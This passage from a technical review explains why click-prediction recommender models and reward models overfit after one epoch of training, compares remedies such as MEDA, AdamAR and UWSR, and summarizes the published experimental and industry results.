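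The bound also doesn't distinguish rare IDs from common ones. A row for an address with one example adds to the sum in the same way as a row for an address with a million. Li and Lyu account for frequency only afterwards, when they divide up the budget. Since K contains the shared network's weights, growth in those weights would also loosen the bound.

### What memorization leaves unexplained

Neither the theory nor the simpler memorization explanation predicts when the fall happens. Norms can grow throughout training, and nothing in the bound changes at the epoch boundary.

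Rare IDs are also present in the first epoch. By the ν²/N formula, rows are noisiest early on, when even fairly common IDs have appeared only once or twice. The model still improves throughout the first epoch while making predictions from these noisy rows.

Memorization also doesn't easily explain how quickly AUC falls. After the first 98 of the roughly 9,800 batches in Zhang and colleagues' second epoch, the model has replayed 1% of its examples, so 99% of the IDs that appear only once have had no second update. Their rows are practically the same as when the model was at its best. If the harm came from rare rows moving further towards their own labels, it should build up gradually over the whole epoch, but AUC drops at the start.

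Finally, a badly fitted row can only spoil a prediction directly if the model looks it up, and an ID that appears once in training may never appear in the test data. In MovieLens, the most striking case, about 85% of the ratings in the period just before Lettich and Gupta's test data came from users who weren't in the training data, so no label had ever updated those users' rows. Most of the films were in the training data, but they have about 750 ratings each on average, so their rows should mostly be well constrained. AUC still fell from 0.68 to 0.51 over four epochs. Memorized user rows can't have spoiled most of those predictions directly, so the damage probably came through the shared network.

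## Why does the fall come at the epoch boundary?

From the start of the second epoch, the model has already trained on every example, so each example reaches the shared network with embedding rows that its own label has already updated. Zhang and colleagues, and later Lettich and Gupta, based their explanations on this difference between epochs. Both place the sudden damage in the shared network, which takes part in every prediction and changes with every batch.

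### Seen and unseen examples

The shared network receives embedding rows, not IDs, so it can only learn how rows relate to labels. Zhang and colleagues proposed that this relation differs between examples the model has already trained on and examples it hasn't. The joint distribution of embeddings and labels, or how often each combination occurs, would then differ between the two groups.

During the first epoch, every training example is new to the model, just like a test example, so what the network learns from the training examples carries over to the test examples. In the second epoch, only the test examples are new. According to the hypothesis, the shared network quickly adapts to the examples it has seen and so gets worse on unseen ones.

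To test the first half of this hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues used the A-distance, a measure of how different two collections of data are. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) gives the usual recipe. Train a simple classifier to tell which collection an item comes from, measure its error rate ε on items held back from its training, and compute

A = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it is perfect. Zhang and colleagues used this measure in the test in the previous section, where a logistic regression separated clicked from unclicked examples by their embedding rows.

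The distance jumped at the start of the second epoch on training examples but stayed level on test examples. Zhang and colleagues also checked two settings in which performance doesn't fall, one with a learning rate of 0.0000001 and one that kept only the most frequent 0.01% of IDs. The distance didn't jump in either. They concluded that the difference between seen and unseen examples could be necessary for the fall.

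Lettich and Gupta object that this hypothesis mixes up two changes. By the second epoch, the rows have had more training in general, and they also contain the label of the example that the model is scoring. Zhang and colleagues' own measurements help to separate the two. Test examples use the same tables, so if general training had made clicks easier to pick out, the distance should have jumped for them too. It stayed level, which suggests that the jump on training examples came from each example's own label.

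The second half of the hypothesis is that the shared network adapts quickly. At every training step, Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest change to any single number in the tables, and did the same for the dense layers. This maximum stayed fairly stable in the tables but suddenly grew in the dense layers at the start of the second epoch. Adam sets the size of each step by comparing the current gradients with recent ones, so the jump suggests that the gradients had become larger, or more consistent in direction, than at the end of the first epoch. A new and easily learned pattern in the network's inputs would have this effect.

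Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to later epochs. Examples that the model trained on at different times may also have different distributions, so the network would have to adapt again at each boundary. This would explain why AUC drops again at the start of the third and later epochs.

### Freezing one part of the model

If the shared network's adaptation causes the fall, freezing the network should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model normally for one epoch, then continued training only part of it. When they trained only the shared network, performance fell as usual, so the fall can happen without any further change to the embeddings. When they trained only the embeddings, the fall was weaker.

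Similar tests by Fan and colleagues on Amazon book reviews seem to conflict with these results. Freezing the tables after the first epoch reduced overfitting, but overfitting stayed severe when they froze the shared network. Liu and colleagues, from the same team at the video company Kuaishou, had earlier tried freezing the tables either from the start or from the second epoch. They reported that the alternatives they tried either failed to converge or overfitted, but didn't give separate results for each.

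The findings may conflict partly because the two teams looked at different aspects of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues asked whether AUC fell abruptly after the first epoch, whereas Fan and colleagues judged how severe the overfitting was over a longer run. A table that keeps training can keep fitting its rows to a handful of labels. Freezing the table stops this, but it still contains traces of the first epoch's labels, which the shared network can learn to use. Freezing would then limit the long-run damage without preventing the initial fall. This is only a possible explanation, since the two teams also used different data and models.

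The network's adaptation can't cause all the overfitting, since Fan and colleagues' model overfitted severely even with its shared network fixed at random starting weights. The adaptation is more useful for explaining why the fall is so sudden.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the example's own label. They split the Amazon data into two halves, trained the embeddings on the first half, then froze them and trained the shared network repeatedly on the second. The embedding rows had been fitted to many labels, but none from the examples the network was repeatedly trained on. Overfitting appeared only after the tenth epoch, instead of at the start of the second. Repetition and noisy rows were both present from the beginning, so neither seems to be enough to cause an early fall.

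Evidence from Alibaba supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Transformers for Discriminative Recommendation via Generative Pretraining*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained embeddings to predict the next product in a user's history, then copied them into a click model. The click model reached an AUC of 0.7456 when the copied embeddings were frozen, but only 0.7162 when click labels could change them. A model trained from scratch reached 0.7175. Both pretrained versions started from the same embeddings, so the difference between them came from letting click labels change those embeddings. *SORT* (2026) describes a ranking model that uses the same pretraining and freezing steps, and its training and validation AUC both rose smoothly over several epochs.

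### How a label helps to predict itself

Lettich and Gupta explain more exactly how a seen example differs from a new one. The first epoch is prequential, meaning that the model predicts each example's label before training on it. By the second epoch, the example's own label has already shifted the rows slightly. The effect of that shift on the new prediction is the example's self-influence.

Suppose a teacher predicts a student's exam score from the student's average mark, but the average includes that same exam. The relationship between averages and exam scores will look stronger than it would for a new exam. If that exam is the only mark in the average, the prediction will be perfect but useless for any future exam.

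The same problem was already known in models without embeddings. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) describe it in *CatBoost*, a paper on a system that predicts with decision trees. Such systems often replace each ID with the average label of the training examples that contain it. Suppose every ID appears once and half of all labels are clicks. Each average then depends only on the example's own label, so a single threshold classifies every training example correctly. New examples have new IDs, which get a default value, so accuracy on them is 50%.

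Leaving the example's own label out of the average doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If every example has the same ID, the averages for clicked examples are slightly lower than the rest, because each one is missing a click, so a threshold can again separate the two groups perfectly. *CatBoost* instead puts the examples in a random order and computes each average from earlier examples only. Click models do something similar in their first epoch, because they process each example before learning from it, but this protection ends at the epoch boundary, when the examples start to repeat.

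When an example is replayed, the shared network can lower the loss by becoming more sensitive to the displacement that the earlier update left in the item's row. The handbag from the previous section has a true click rate of 2%, but the one user who saw it clicked, and the update raised z by 0.5. On replay the model therefore predicts 3.3%, and the loss is 3.42. If the shared network were twice as sensitive to the displacement, the prediction would rise to 5.3% and the loss would fall to 2.95, so training pushes the network in that direction.

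The same change raises the expected loss for a new user, who has a 2% chance of clicking. The loss would be 0.098 with a correct prediction of 2%, but it is 0.101 with a prediction of 3.3% and 0.112 with 5.3%. Greater sensitivity to the row has therefore lowered the training loss but raised the loss on new data.

This account explains the timing because every example the model trains on in the second epoch has already left a trace of its label in the weights, whereas in the first epoch none has, apart from any duplicates in the data. If an ID appears only once, the trace is intact because no other example has updated that ID's embedding row. For a common ID, many later updates have diluted the trace.

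This account also explains why the fall is so fast. Early in the second epoch, most rare rows haven't had their second update, but every batch changes the shared network. Those changes can affect every prediction, including predictions for IDs that haven't come up again yet.

Li and Lyu suggest that rare rows could also cause trouble because the shared network keeps changing between a rare ID's updates, so the ID's row may no longer suit the network when the model next uses it. This may well happen, but it should already affect test predictions late in the first epoch, when performance is still improving, so it doesn't explain why the damage begins at the boundary.

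### A model with one number per ID

Lettich and Gupta work out the effect exactly for a very simple model. Each ID x has a true value μ, and each of its labels is

y = μ + ε,

where ε is noise specific to that example. Across IDs, μ has mean zero and variance τ². The noise also has mean zero, and its variance is ν². The labels here are continuous numbers instead of clicks, which makes the algebra simpler.

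The row for an ID is a single number e, the average of its N labels. It equals μ plus the average of the N noise terms, so its error has variance

Σ = ν²/N.

The shared network is also a single number, the weight w, and the prediction is w × e. When w = 0, the row's value e has no effect on the prediction, and when w = 1, the prediction equals e.

For a fresh label, the noise in the label is independent of the error in the row. The expected squared error is

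L_fresh(w) = (1 − w)²τ² + ν² + w²Σ.

The first term is the cost of discounting the true value, the second is noise that no model can predict, and the third is the cost of passing on the row's error. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

w = τ²/(τ² + Σ).

This is less than 1 whenever the row contains any error. The less reliable the row, the more the model should discount it.

On replay, the label is one of the N that went into the average. Its noise makes up 1/N of the row's error, so the two have a covariance of ν²/N, which is Σ again. Expanding the square now gives an extra term:

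L_replay(w) = L_fresh(w) − 2wΣ.

This equals (1 − w)²(τ² + Σ) + ν² − Σ, which is smallest at w = 1. Replay therefore favors giving the row full weight, however unreliable it is.

The extra term is an example of a general result about squared error. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) explains that training error understates the error on new labels for the same inputs by twice the average covariance between each label and its own prediction. In the simple model, that covariance is wΣ for an ID with a given true value.

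If the network moves to w = 1, its loss on fresh labels exceeds the best possible loss by

L_fresh(1) − L_fresh(τ²/(τ² + Σ)) = Σ²/(τ² + Σ).

Suppose τ² = 1 and ν² = 4, so that one label contains four times as much noise as signal.

| Examples per ID (N) | Row error variance (Σ) | Best weight on fresh data | Best weight on replay | Excess fresh loss at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
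| 10 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.0015 |

With one example per ID, raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 reduces the replay loss from 3.2 to zero, because each row then exactly copies its only label. The fresh loss rises from 4.8 to 8. With 100 examples per ID, the best weight for replayed examples is almost the same as the best weight for fresh ones, and moving from the second to the first does almost no harm. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the fall weakens as they remove rare IDs.

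The simple model fits the rows first and then finds the best weight, whereas a real click model trains both together. The simple model also doesn't predict how fast the weight would move from one value to the other. How sudden the fall is depends on how quickly the shared network adapts, and Zhang and colleagues found that it adapts quickly.

### From one number to a neural network

In a neural network no single weight determines how much a row matters, so Lettich and Gupta use the sensitivity s, which is how much the output z changes when the row changes slightly. They measure how well the data determine a row by its information I, which grows as more examples update the row. A rare ID's row has low information, so its value is uncertain.

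Their analysis covers one row at a time and approximates the loss by a quadratic curve. When the row is a single number, the argument has three steps.

1. Suppose the model predicts p and the label is y. Fitting the row to that label moves it by about (y − p)s/I. A row with little information moves further.
2. On replay, the network multiplies this displacement by its sensitivity, so z shifts by (y − p)s²/I. The shift is upward after a click and downward otherwise, which is always the right direction for that label.
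3. The shift therefore lowers the loss on the example's own label, compared with an independent label for the same input, by (y − p)²s²/I. If the predictions are accurate, this advantage averages p(1 − p)s²/I.

In the first epoch there is no such advantage. The row's error adds an expected loss of about ½p(1 − p)s²/I, with I measured before the update. Both expressions contain s²/I, but one is a cost and the other a benefit. First-epoch training discourages the network from being sensitive to poorly determined rows, and replay encourages it. (Lettich and Gupta's proposed remedy, uncertainty-weighted sensitivity regularization, adds a penalty of this form after the first epoch.)

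### Creating the same condition in the first epoch

If self-influence is harmful, it should also do harm in the first epoch if the model uses a label before predicting it. Ordinary training computes one set of predictions for a batch, then updates the embeddings and the shared network together. To create this condition, Lettich and Gupta changed the order of the updates and split them into two passes over each batch, keeping the total number of updates the same.

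The embeddings-first version updated only the embedding rows, scored the same examples again, and then updated the shared network. Each example's rows therefore already contained information about its label when the network learned from it. The network-first version reversed the order, so the network learned from each example before its label affected the rows.

The table compares both versions with ordinary training after one epoch. The third column shows how much the loss on the same batch fell after the first of the two updates.

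| Data set | Updated first | Reduction in batch loss | Change in validation loss | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Electronics | Embeddings | 10.93% | +13.14% | +474.3% |
| Amazon Electronics | Shared network | 0.22% | +0.44% | −4.8% |
| MovieLens | Embeddings | 1.43% | +2.90% | +54.0% |
| MovieLens | Shared network | 0.19% | +0.21% | −0.1% |
| Avazu | Embeddings | 1.73% | +1.86% | +56.4% |
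| Avazu | Shared network | 0.15% | −0.31% | +4.6% |

Updating the embeddings first made validation loss worse on all three data sets. On Amazon Electronics, the network became 5.7 times as sensitive to the embedding rows as it was under ordinary training. Sensitivity grew most for rows with low support, as the theory predicts. Updating the shared network first had little effect, so splitting the update in two can't alone explain the increase in loss.

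This experiment is the best evidence that self-influence can harm a click model. It held the data, the architecture and the number of updates fixed, and produced the damage without a second epoch. It used only two random seeds, which is enough to make the large effects credible but not to tell whether changes of a few tenths of a percent are real.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the ordinary fall comes from self-influence, and Lettich and Gupta say that this still needs measuring. Its effects differ in size from those of an ordinary second epoch. On Amazon Electronics, validation loss rose by 13.1% when the embeddings were updated first, but an ordinary second epoch left test loss almost unchanged. On Avazu, loss rose more after an ordinary second epoch (4.5%) than in the experiment (1.9%). On MovieLens, it rose by 2.9% in the experiment and 1.9% after an ordinary second epoch.

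A plausible explanation for the mismatch on Amazon Electronics is that the experiment trains the network on each example immediately after its label has altered the rows. In an ordinary second epoch, other examples have altered those rows in the meantime. With about 14 training examples per user and 41 per product, roughly 13 other examples will have updated the user's row, and 40 the product's, before an example returns, so the label's trace in those rows should be much weaker. The experiment can therefore exaggerate the effect of an ordinary second epoch, especially for IDs that appear in a moderate number of examples.

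MovieLens is harder to explain. Its users average at least 115 training ratings each, and its films average several hundred. With the variances used above, the simple model predicts an excess loss of only about 0.001 for an ID with 115 examples, yet MovieLens has the largest fall in AUC over four epochs. A real row has 32 numbers instead of one, and the network combines it with other rows, which the row-by-row analysis leaves out. The network may therefore store details of particular ratings that an average would lose. Most of the later ratings also come from new users, whose rows no label has updated. The network may come to rely on user rows at the expense of genres and other features, which would make it worse at predicting these users' ratings.

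Some overfitting also begins before the model sees any example a second time. Wang and colleagues trained click models of four sizes on 1.6 billion examples from Alibaba. The performance of all four dropped abruptly at the epoch boundary. But validation AUC had almost stopped improving partway through the first epoch, while training AUC kept rising quickly. Wang and colleagues call this within-one-epoch overfitting and treat it as a separate problem. An example's own label can't have caused it, because the model hadn't yet learned from that label.

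## Can click models be trained for several epochs?

Yes, at least three methods let a click model train for four epochs without the usual collapse, although on some data sets the extra epochs help very little. MEDA erases the embedding rows before each new epoch. AdamAR shrinks rows that have gone a long time without an update. UWSR restrains the shared network instead of the rows. Because these methods act on different parts of the model, their results also help test the explanations in the last two sections.

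### MEDA: reset the tables

Liu and colleagues introduced MEDA (multi-epoch learning with data augmentation) in 2023, and Fan and colleagues extended it a year later. The basic version has three steps.

1. Fill the embedding tables and the shared network with random numbers, and train both for one epoch.
2. Fill the tables with new random numbers, but keep the shared network.
3. Train both for another epoch, then go back to step 2.

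The old network is still useful after the reset, even though the handbag's new row has nothing to do with its old one. Training loss rises slightly at the start of each epoch, then falls slowly, as it would on new data. Fan and colleagues conclude that the network learns how rows relate to one another, and that their exact values matter less. In their experiments, the network's weights became more alike from one epoch to the next, while the tables at the end of each epoch still differed widely. Each new table in effect gives the network a fresh version of the same data, hence the term "data augmentation".

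Liu and colleagues tested five click models on two public data sets, and two epochs with MEDA beat one ordinary epoch in every case. For the simplest model, AUC rose from 0.8355 to 0.8450 on Amazon book reviews and from 0.8714 to 0.9034 on clicks from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Two MEDA epochs on half of the Taobao data gave 0.8864, better than one ordinary epoch on all of it. On the sparser Amazon data, Fan and colleagues needed ten epochs on half of the data to match one epoch on all of it. With a quarter of the data, the model hadn't matched that result after 16 epochs.

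When an example returns in the second epoch, its embedding rows contain no trace of its label, just as in the first. The shared network has already trained on that label, yet performance doesn't fall, so whatever the network has memorized about individual examples seems to do little harm. We can't infer much more about the cause from MEDA. Its reset removes the label traces behind self-influence, but it also removes any memorized noise and makes the rows small again, so its success fits every explanation discussed so far.

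MEDA discards good rows along with bad ones. The row for a product category, for example, may have learned from thousands of examples and be in no danger of overfitting. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding noise to each row according to its frequency instead. *EST*, Alibaba's large click model, avoids the problem by starting every epoch with the tables of the existing production model and carrying over only the new shared network. Training for several epochs in this way raised AUC within each user's impressions by a further 0.44%.

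Resetting the tables is also a problem when data arrive in stages, because it erases what they learned from earlier stages. Fan and colleagues instead keep a separate table for each planned epoch, along with a single shared network. When a new batch of data arrives, each table trains on it once, in turn, so no table trains on the same example twice or has to be reset. But four epochs require four sets of tables, which takes a lot of memory when the tables make up nearly all of the model.

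### AdamAR: shrink the idle rows

AdamAR is Li and Lyu's practical version of their rule that the penalty on a row should be inversely proportional to its ID's frequency. Instead of counting appearances, it measures how long the row has been idle, since an ID that appears half as often has gaps about twice as long. When it updates a row, it first computes

λ = min(1, αI),

where I is the number of steps since the row's last update and α is a strength that developers tune. It then multiplies the row by 1 − λ and adds the usual Adam step.

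If α is 0.001, an update shrinks a row by 1% after 10 idle steps and by 34% after 344, the average gap for an IP address in the iPinYou data. After 1,000 idle steps, none of the row's old value remains, and its new value depends only on the latest Adam step. The shared network's weights change in every batch, so their I is always zero and they never shrink. Li and Lyu point out that MEDA, if it resets rows to zero, is a special case with no shrinkage during an epoch and complete shrinkage at the end.

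After four epochs, AdamAR had a higher AUC than MEDA on all four of Li and Lyu's data sets, with each of the four networks they tested. But this advantage did not always come from the later epochs. The table shows results for their plain network.

| Data set | Adam, 1 epoch | AdamAR, 1 epoch | AdamAR, 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | 0.7461 | 0.7617 | 0.7629 |
| LZD | 0.7118 | 0.7229 | 0.7234 |
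| iPinYou | 0.7515 | 0.7566 | 0.7724 |
| Amazon Electronics | 0.8482 | 0.8507 | 0.8686 |

On Avazu and LZD, nearly all of AdamAR's improvement came in the first epoch, and three more epochs added about 0.001 or less. On iPinYou and Amazon Electronics, most of the improvement came in later epochs. The first-epoch gains can't come from preventing self-influence, because no example has been repeated yet. AdamAR probably also reduces the ordinary noise in rare rows, and this noise harms predictions from the start.

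### UWSR: restrain the shared network

Lettich and Gupta found that replaying the training data encourages the shared network to rely on poorly determined rows. They designed UWSR (uncertainty-weighted sensitivity regularization) to counteract this.

1. Train normally for one epoch. For each row, add up the squared size of the gradients it receives. A row with a large total has learned from a lot of data, so the total serves as an estimate of its information.
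2. Give each row a weight u that is inversely proportional to this total, scale the weights so that they average 1, and freeze them.
3. From the second epoch on, minimize

cross-entropy + λ Σ u‖s‖².

The sum runs over the rows that the example looks up, s is the sensitivity of the output z to the row, and λ is again a strength to tune. The penalty is tiny when the model relies on the row for a common category, but large when it relies on the row for a handbag with one impression. The penalty keeps everything the tables learned in the first epoch and lets them go on learning.

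Since s is itself a gradient, training has to differentiate through it, which takes extra computation. On Amazon Electronics, each step after the first epoch took 18% longer, and the whole run took 13% longer. UWSR also assumes a fixed data set. If new data kept arriving, developers would have to keep updating the weights u.

### A common benchmark

Lettich and Gupta compared the methods on three data sets, with the same network and test AUC averaged over five runs. They chose the strength of each penalty using validation data.

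| Training | Amazon Electronics | Avazu | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch, Adam | 0.8523 | 0.7405 | 0.6766 |
| Four epochs, Adam | 0.8233 | 0.6837 | 0.5097 |
| Four epochs, MEDA | 0.8649 | 0.7413 | 0.6707 |
| Four epochs, AdamAR | 0.8656 | 0.7501 | 0.6752 |
| Four epochs, UWSR with equal weights | 0.8516 | 0.7407 | 0.6820 |
| Four epochs, UWSR | 0.8754 | 0.7547 | 0.6824 |

All of these remedies prevent the collapse, and UWSR has the highest AUC on each data set. Its advantage over one epoch of Adam is clear on Amazon Electronics (0.0231) and Avazu (0.0141). On MovieLens the advantage is only 0.0058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0165 to 0.0281, so it could easily be due to chance. UWSR's AUC on MovieLens was higher after two epochs (0.6951) and then declined, so UWSR seems to have slowed the overfitting there without stopping it.

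With the other methods, avoiding the fall is easier than gaining from more training. MEDA's improvement on Avazu is 0.0008, well within the noise. AdamAR looks better on Avazu, but it had already reached 0.7489 after one epoch, so the next three added only 0.0012. This matches Li and Lyu's own result.

The four-epoch runs use four times as many gradient steps as the one-epoch run, so the benchmark shows that additional training can help, but not that it is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Lettich and Gupta also report a single learning rate, and a better-tuned single epoch might narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate in the second epoch, or training only part of the model, and found no significant gain over a well-tuned single epoch. The benchmark comes from the inventors of UWSR, so an independent comparison would be valuable. UWSR did improve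 validation AUC on Amazon Electronics with two other network designs, by at least 0.03 each, so its success there doesn't depend on one architecture.

### What the remedies reveal about the cause

MEDA removes the stored labels without restricting how the shared network adapts, while UWSR leaves the labels in the rows and reduces the network's reliance on the least certain ones. Either change prevents most of the damage, so the damage seems to come from the interaction between the rows and the network. The rows carry traces of labels, and the network learns to rely on them too heavily.

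This interaction doesn't account for all overfitting, since the rows in Fan and colleagues' model also overfitted while the shared network stayed frozen.

As a control, the equal-weight version of UWSR discourages sensitivity to every row by the same amount, however much data the row was trained on. On Amazon Electronics and Avazu, four epochs with this version performed about as well as one epoch of Adam, while the version that penalizes uncertain rows more heavily did much better. So it matters which rows the network relies on, as the self-influence explanation predicts. On MovieLens the two versions performed equally well, which fits the earlier evidence that something other than rare rows causes much of the damage there.

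UWSR does not fully isolate the shared network's role. Training adjusts both the network and the rows to reduce the penalty, so some of the benefit could come from changes in the rows.

Under UWSR, row norms grew on all three data sets while validation loss improved, so growing norms aren't enough to cause the fall in performance after one epoch. But Lettich and Gupta's curves cover only one run per data set, and norm growth could still contribute in other models.

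Shrinking a row reduces its norm, but it also erases part of what an earlier label left in it. AdamAR could therefore work well because it weakens self-influence, even if large norms were harmless. The two effects are hard to separate because any method that shrinks a rare row before its ID returns produces both.

### Why studies disagree about weight decay

Weight decay also shrinks embedding rows, but studies disagree on whether it helps. Zhang and colleagues found it useless. Li and Lyu applied it only to the embedding tables, and their plain network's AUC on Avazu stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 for four epochs. Lettich and Gupta tested a version called active-row AdamW on the same data, and AUC still fell to 0.7191.

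These studies used the same name for different procedures.

| Study | What shrinks | When | How the strength was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Network weights in general | Every step | Comparison of several values |
| Li and Lyu | Embedding rows only | Apparently every step | Best of 12 values on validation data |
| Lettich and Gupta | Embedding rows in the current batch | Only when a batch uses them | Best value on validation data, chosen separately for each number of epochs |

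The timing of weight decay makes a large difference for rare IDs. Suppose weight decay removes 0.01% of a row each time it is applied, an epoch has 14,000 batches, and an ID appears once per epoch. If all rows shrink at every step, about 25% of the row is left when its ID returns, since 0.9999^14,000 ≈ 0.25. If rows shrink only when a batch uses them, 99.99% is left. A row used in every batch shrinks by the same amount either way.

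Active-row decay therefore acts mainly on common IDs, the opposite of Li and Lyu's rule. It leaves the label traces in rare rows almost untouched, and a strength high enough to erase them would ruin the common rows. This probably explains its poor results. On Amazon Electronics, its AUC after two epochs was 0.8594, the same as with no decay, which suggests that a negligible strength scored best on the validation data. After four epochs its AUC was 0.7811, lower than the 0.8233 of plain training. Cross-entropy rose less, to 24% above its one-epoch value compared with 95% for plain training, so the decay made the model less overconfident but worsened its ranking. It helped most on MovieLens, where AUC after four epochs was 0.6777, about the same as after one.

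Li and Lyu's pseudocode for AdamAR updates every parameter at every step, which suggests that idle rows shrink under their weight decay, though they don't say so outright. However, their discussion of AdamAR sometimes reads as if a row shrinks only when its ID next appears. In that case the shared network would use the old row, with its label trace, before it shrank, and it would be harder to explain the method's success by self-influence.

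Both procedures seem to shrink idle rows, so something else must explain why Zhang and colleagues' result differs from Li and Lyu's. Zhang and colleagues describe a single decay strength for the whole network. A strength that suits the rare rows might be too high for the dense layers, which hold patterns that every prediction needs. Li and Lyu also found that constant weight decay is very sensitive to its strength, and that data sets with more rare IDs need less of it. With 22 million IDs in Zhang and colleagues' data, the range of useful strengths may have been narrow enough to miss. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running all the versions on one data set.

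Even embedding-only decay isn't reliable. In Li and Lyu's experiment on Amazon Electronics, it raised AUC to 0.8571 after two epochs, but AUC fell to 0.8276 by the fourth, not much better than the 0.8180 without it. Li and Lyu show their tuning results at the end of the second epoch. If they also chose the decay strength then, it may have been too weak for a longer run. AdamAR was less sensitive to its strength, which may be its main practical advantage over constant decay.

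### Multi-epoch training in industry

Liu, Fan and their colleagues developed MEDA at Kuaishou, which uses it to rank advertisements. On the company's data for predicting purchases, training for two epochs with MEDA raised AUC from 0.8489 to 0.8522. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained with MEDA on two weeks of data performs about as well as one trained normally on a month of data.

The company then ran a live test for nine days. Fan and colleagues report that AUC rose by 0.14%, user retention by 6.6% and revenue by 0.32%. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported the same AUC gain from a nine-day test, but a 4.6% rise in revenue. Neither paper explains the difference. The 0.32% figure is for the platform's overall revenue, and the 4.6% figure may cover only part of it, but neither is a safe estimate of what another company could expect.

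Alibaba's international commerce group has fully deployed Li and Lyu's method in its sponsored search, but they give no results from live traffic.

At Huawei, Biçici and Çetinyamaç (July 2026) made the input less sparse instead of changing how the tables train. Removing sparse fields allowed more epochs and reduced log loss (cross-entropy) by 5.5%. Lowering the learning rate reduced log loss by 4.1%, about three-quarters as much, without adding any useful epochs, although they describe this gain as only incremental. In live traffic, revenue per thousand impressions rose by 2.0% and the conversion rate by 3.4%. They didn't separate the effect of better features from that of additional epochs, so these gains are weak evidence for multi-epoch training itself.

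Pinterest has tried two approaches. One is to train the embedding tables in a much simpler model first and then transfer them to the full model, as Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Taming the One-Epoch Phenomenon in Online Recommendation System*. They train the tables with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of matching pairs and pushes others apart. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) applies the same idea to advertising. In that paper, a matching pair is a user and a Pin (an image post) that the user interacted with, and the other pairs combine the user with Pins from the same batch or with random Pins.

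Hsu and colleagues could train this first stage for several epochs without overfitting, and they report significant gains in engagement across the site, though their abstract gives no figures. This would be expected if overfitting comes from a large shared network learning to exploit the rows, because the simple model has little of that network. But the loss is different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

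Pinterest also tried training its conversion models directly for two epochs. Qiu and colleagues compared plain training with MEDA and with their own method, which slows the learning of rare rows. On their larger data set, MEDA's test loss for purchases after a click was 0.28% lower than plain training's after the second epoch. For outcomes with more positive labels, the three methods mostly performed about equally well.

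Even these differences didn't last. Pinterest keeps training its models daily on new data, and after two days all three two-epoch models predicted purchases equally well. Their AUC, averaged over the days of testing, was 0.18% to 0.20% higher than that of a model that had started with one epoch, so the second epoch helped with or without a remedy. On the smaller data set, where overfitting was worse, the plain two-epoch model started below the one-epoch model and took eight days to catch up with the model whose rare rows were trained more slowly.

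Qiu and colleagues conclude that a company with a steady supply of new data may not need a special remedy if the overfitting is mild. They report no live results for two-epoch training. In production, they set the learning rate for the embedding tables to 50 times that of the rest of the model, which helps the tables learn more from each pass.

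## What happens to reward models in the second epoch?

Held-out loss usually gets worse when a reward model trains for more than one epoch. Held-out accuracy tends to change less, and in some experiments with low learning rates it rises. There is much less evidence for reward models than for click models. Some of the best-known warnings about a second epoch are single sentences in long technical reports, with no curve or number, and other papers cite them as a reason to stop after one epoch.

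### The warning from InstructGPT

When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT in 2022, they trained its 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but the model quickly overfitted when trained for several epochs, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". The paper gives no figures for the deterioration.

With 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, an epoch of reward model training took about 520 updates, compared with 9,800 for Zhang and colleagues' click model. A reward model starts from a trained language model, so it needs far fewer updates to fit its data.

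Ouyang and colleagues also saw their reward model overfit within a single epoch when they shuffled all the comparisons together. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them, so after shuffling, a response could contribute to as many as eight updates per epoch. They then put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same batch, so that each response contributed to only one. The model no longer overfitted, and its validation loss and accuracy were much better.

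This result suggests that repetition can hurt a reward model's accuracy as well as its loss, and that the harm can begin before an epoch ends. However, grouping the comparisons also changes the size and make-up of each batch, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

### Later reports from developers

The most dramatic description is in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name. It says that reward models tend to memorize heavily, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". The report gives no figure or metric for this, so the collapse could have been in loss, accuracy or both.

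Cohere avoided the problem by not repeating any data. It trained the reward model once on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then once on about 350,000 better ones at a much lower learning rate. Many of the labels were probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices. The model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Cohere evidently took the collapse seriously enough to design its training around it, but the model's score doesn't show how bad a second epoch would have been.

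NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model with 72 billion parameters trained on 82,000 preference pairs, which takes about 320 updates per epoch. The researchers tried longer training and found that one epoch gave the best results. "Best" probably means the highest accuracy on RewardBench, their main way of choosing between reward models. They list RewardBench scores for seven choices of starting model but none for the longer runs, so the second epoch may have done serious damage or just added nothing.

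Other papers adopt the one-epoch limit without testing it. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because such models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", citing earlier work. It trains its generative reward models, which output their judgments as text, for three epochs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses one epoch for Bradley–Terry models but two for models that predict numerical ratings. It also saves each model every 20 updates and keeps the version with the best validation accuracy, so some of its Bradley–Terry models may have trained for less than a full epoch.

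These recipes show how widely developers believe in the limit, but they aren't additional measurements of it. They also suggest that developers see the problem as specific to Bradley–Terry training. One possible reason is that the loss for predicting a rating of 4 is lowest when the model outputs 4, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score margin on a training pair grows.

### Training curves at the epoch boundary

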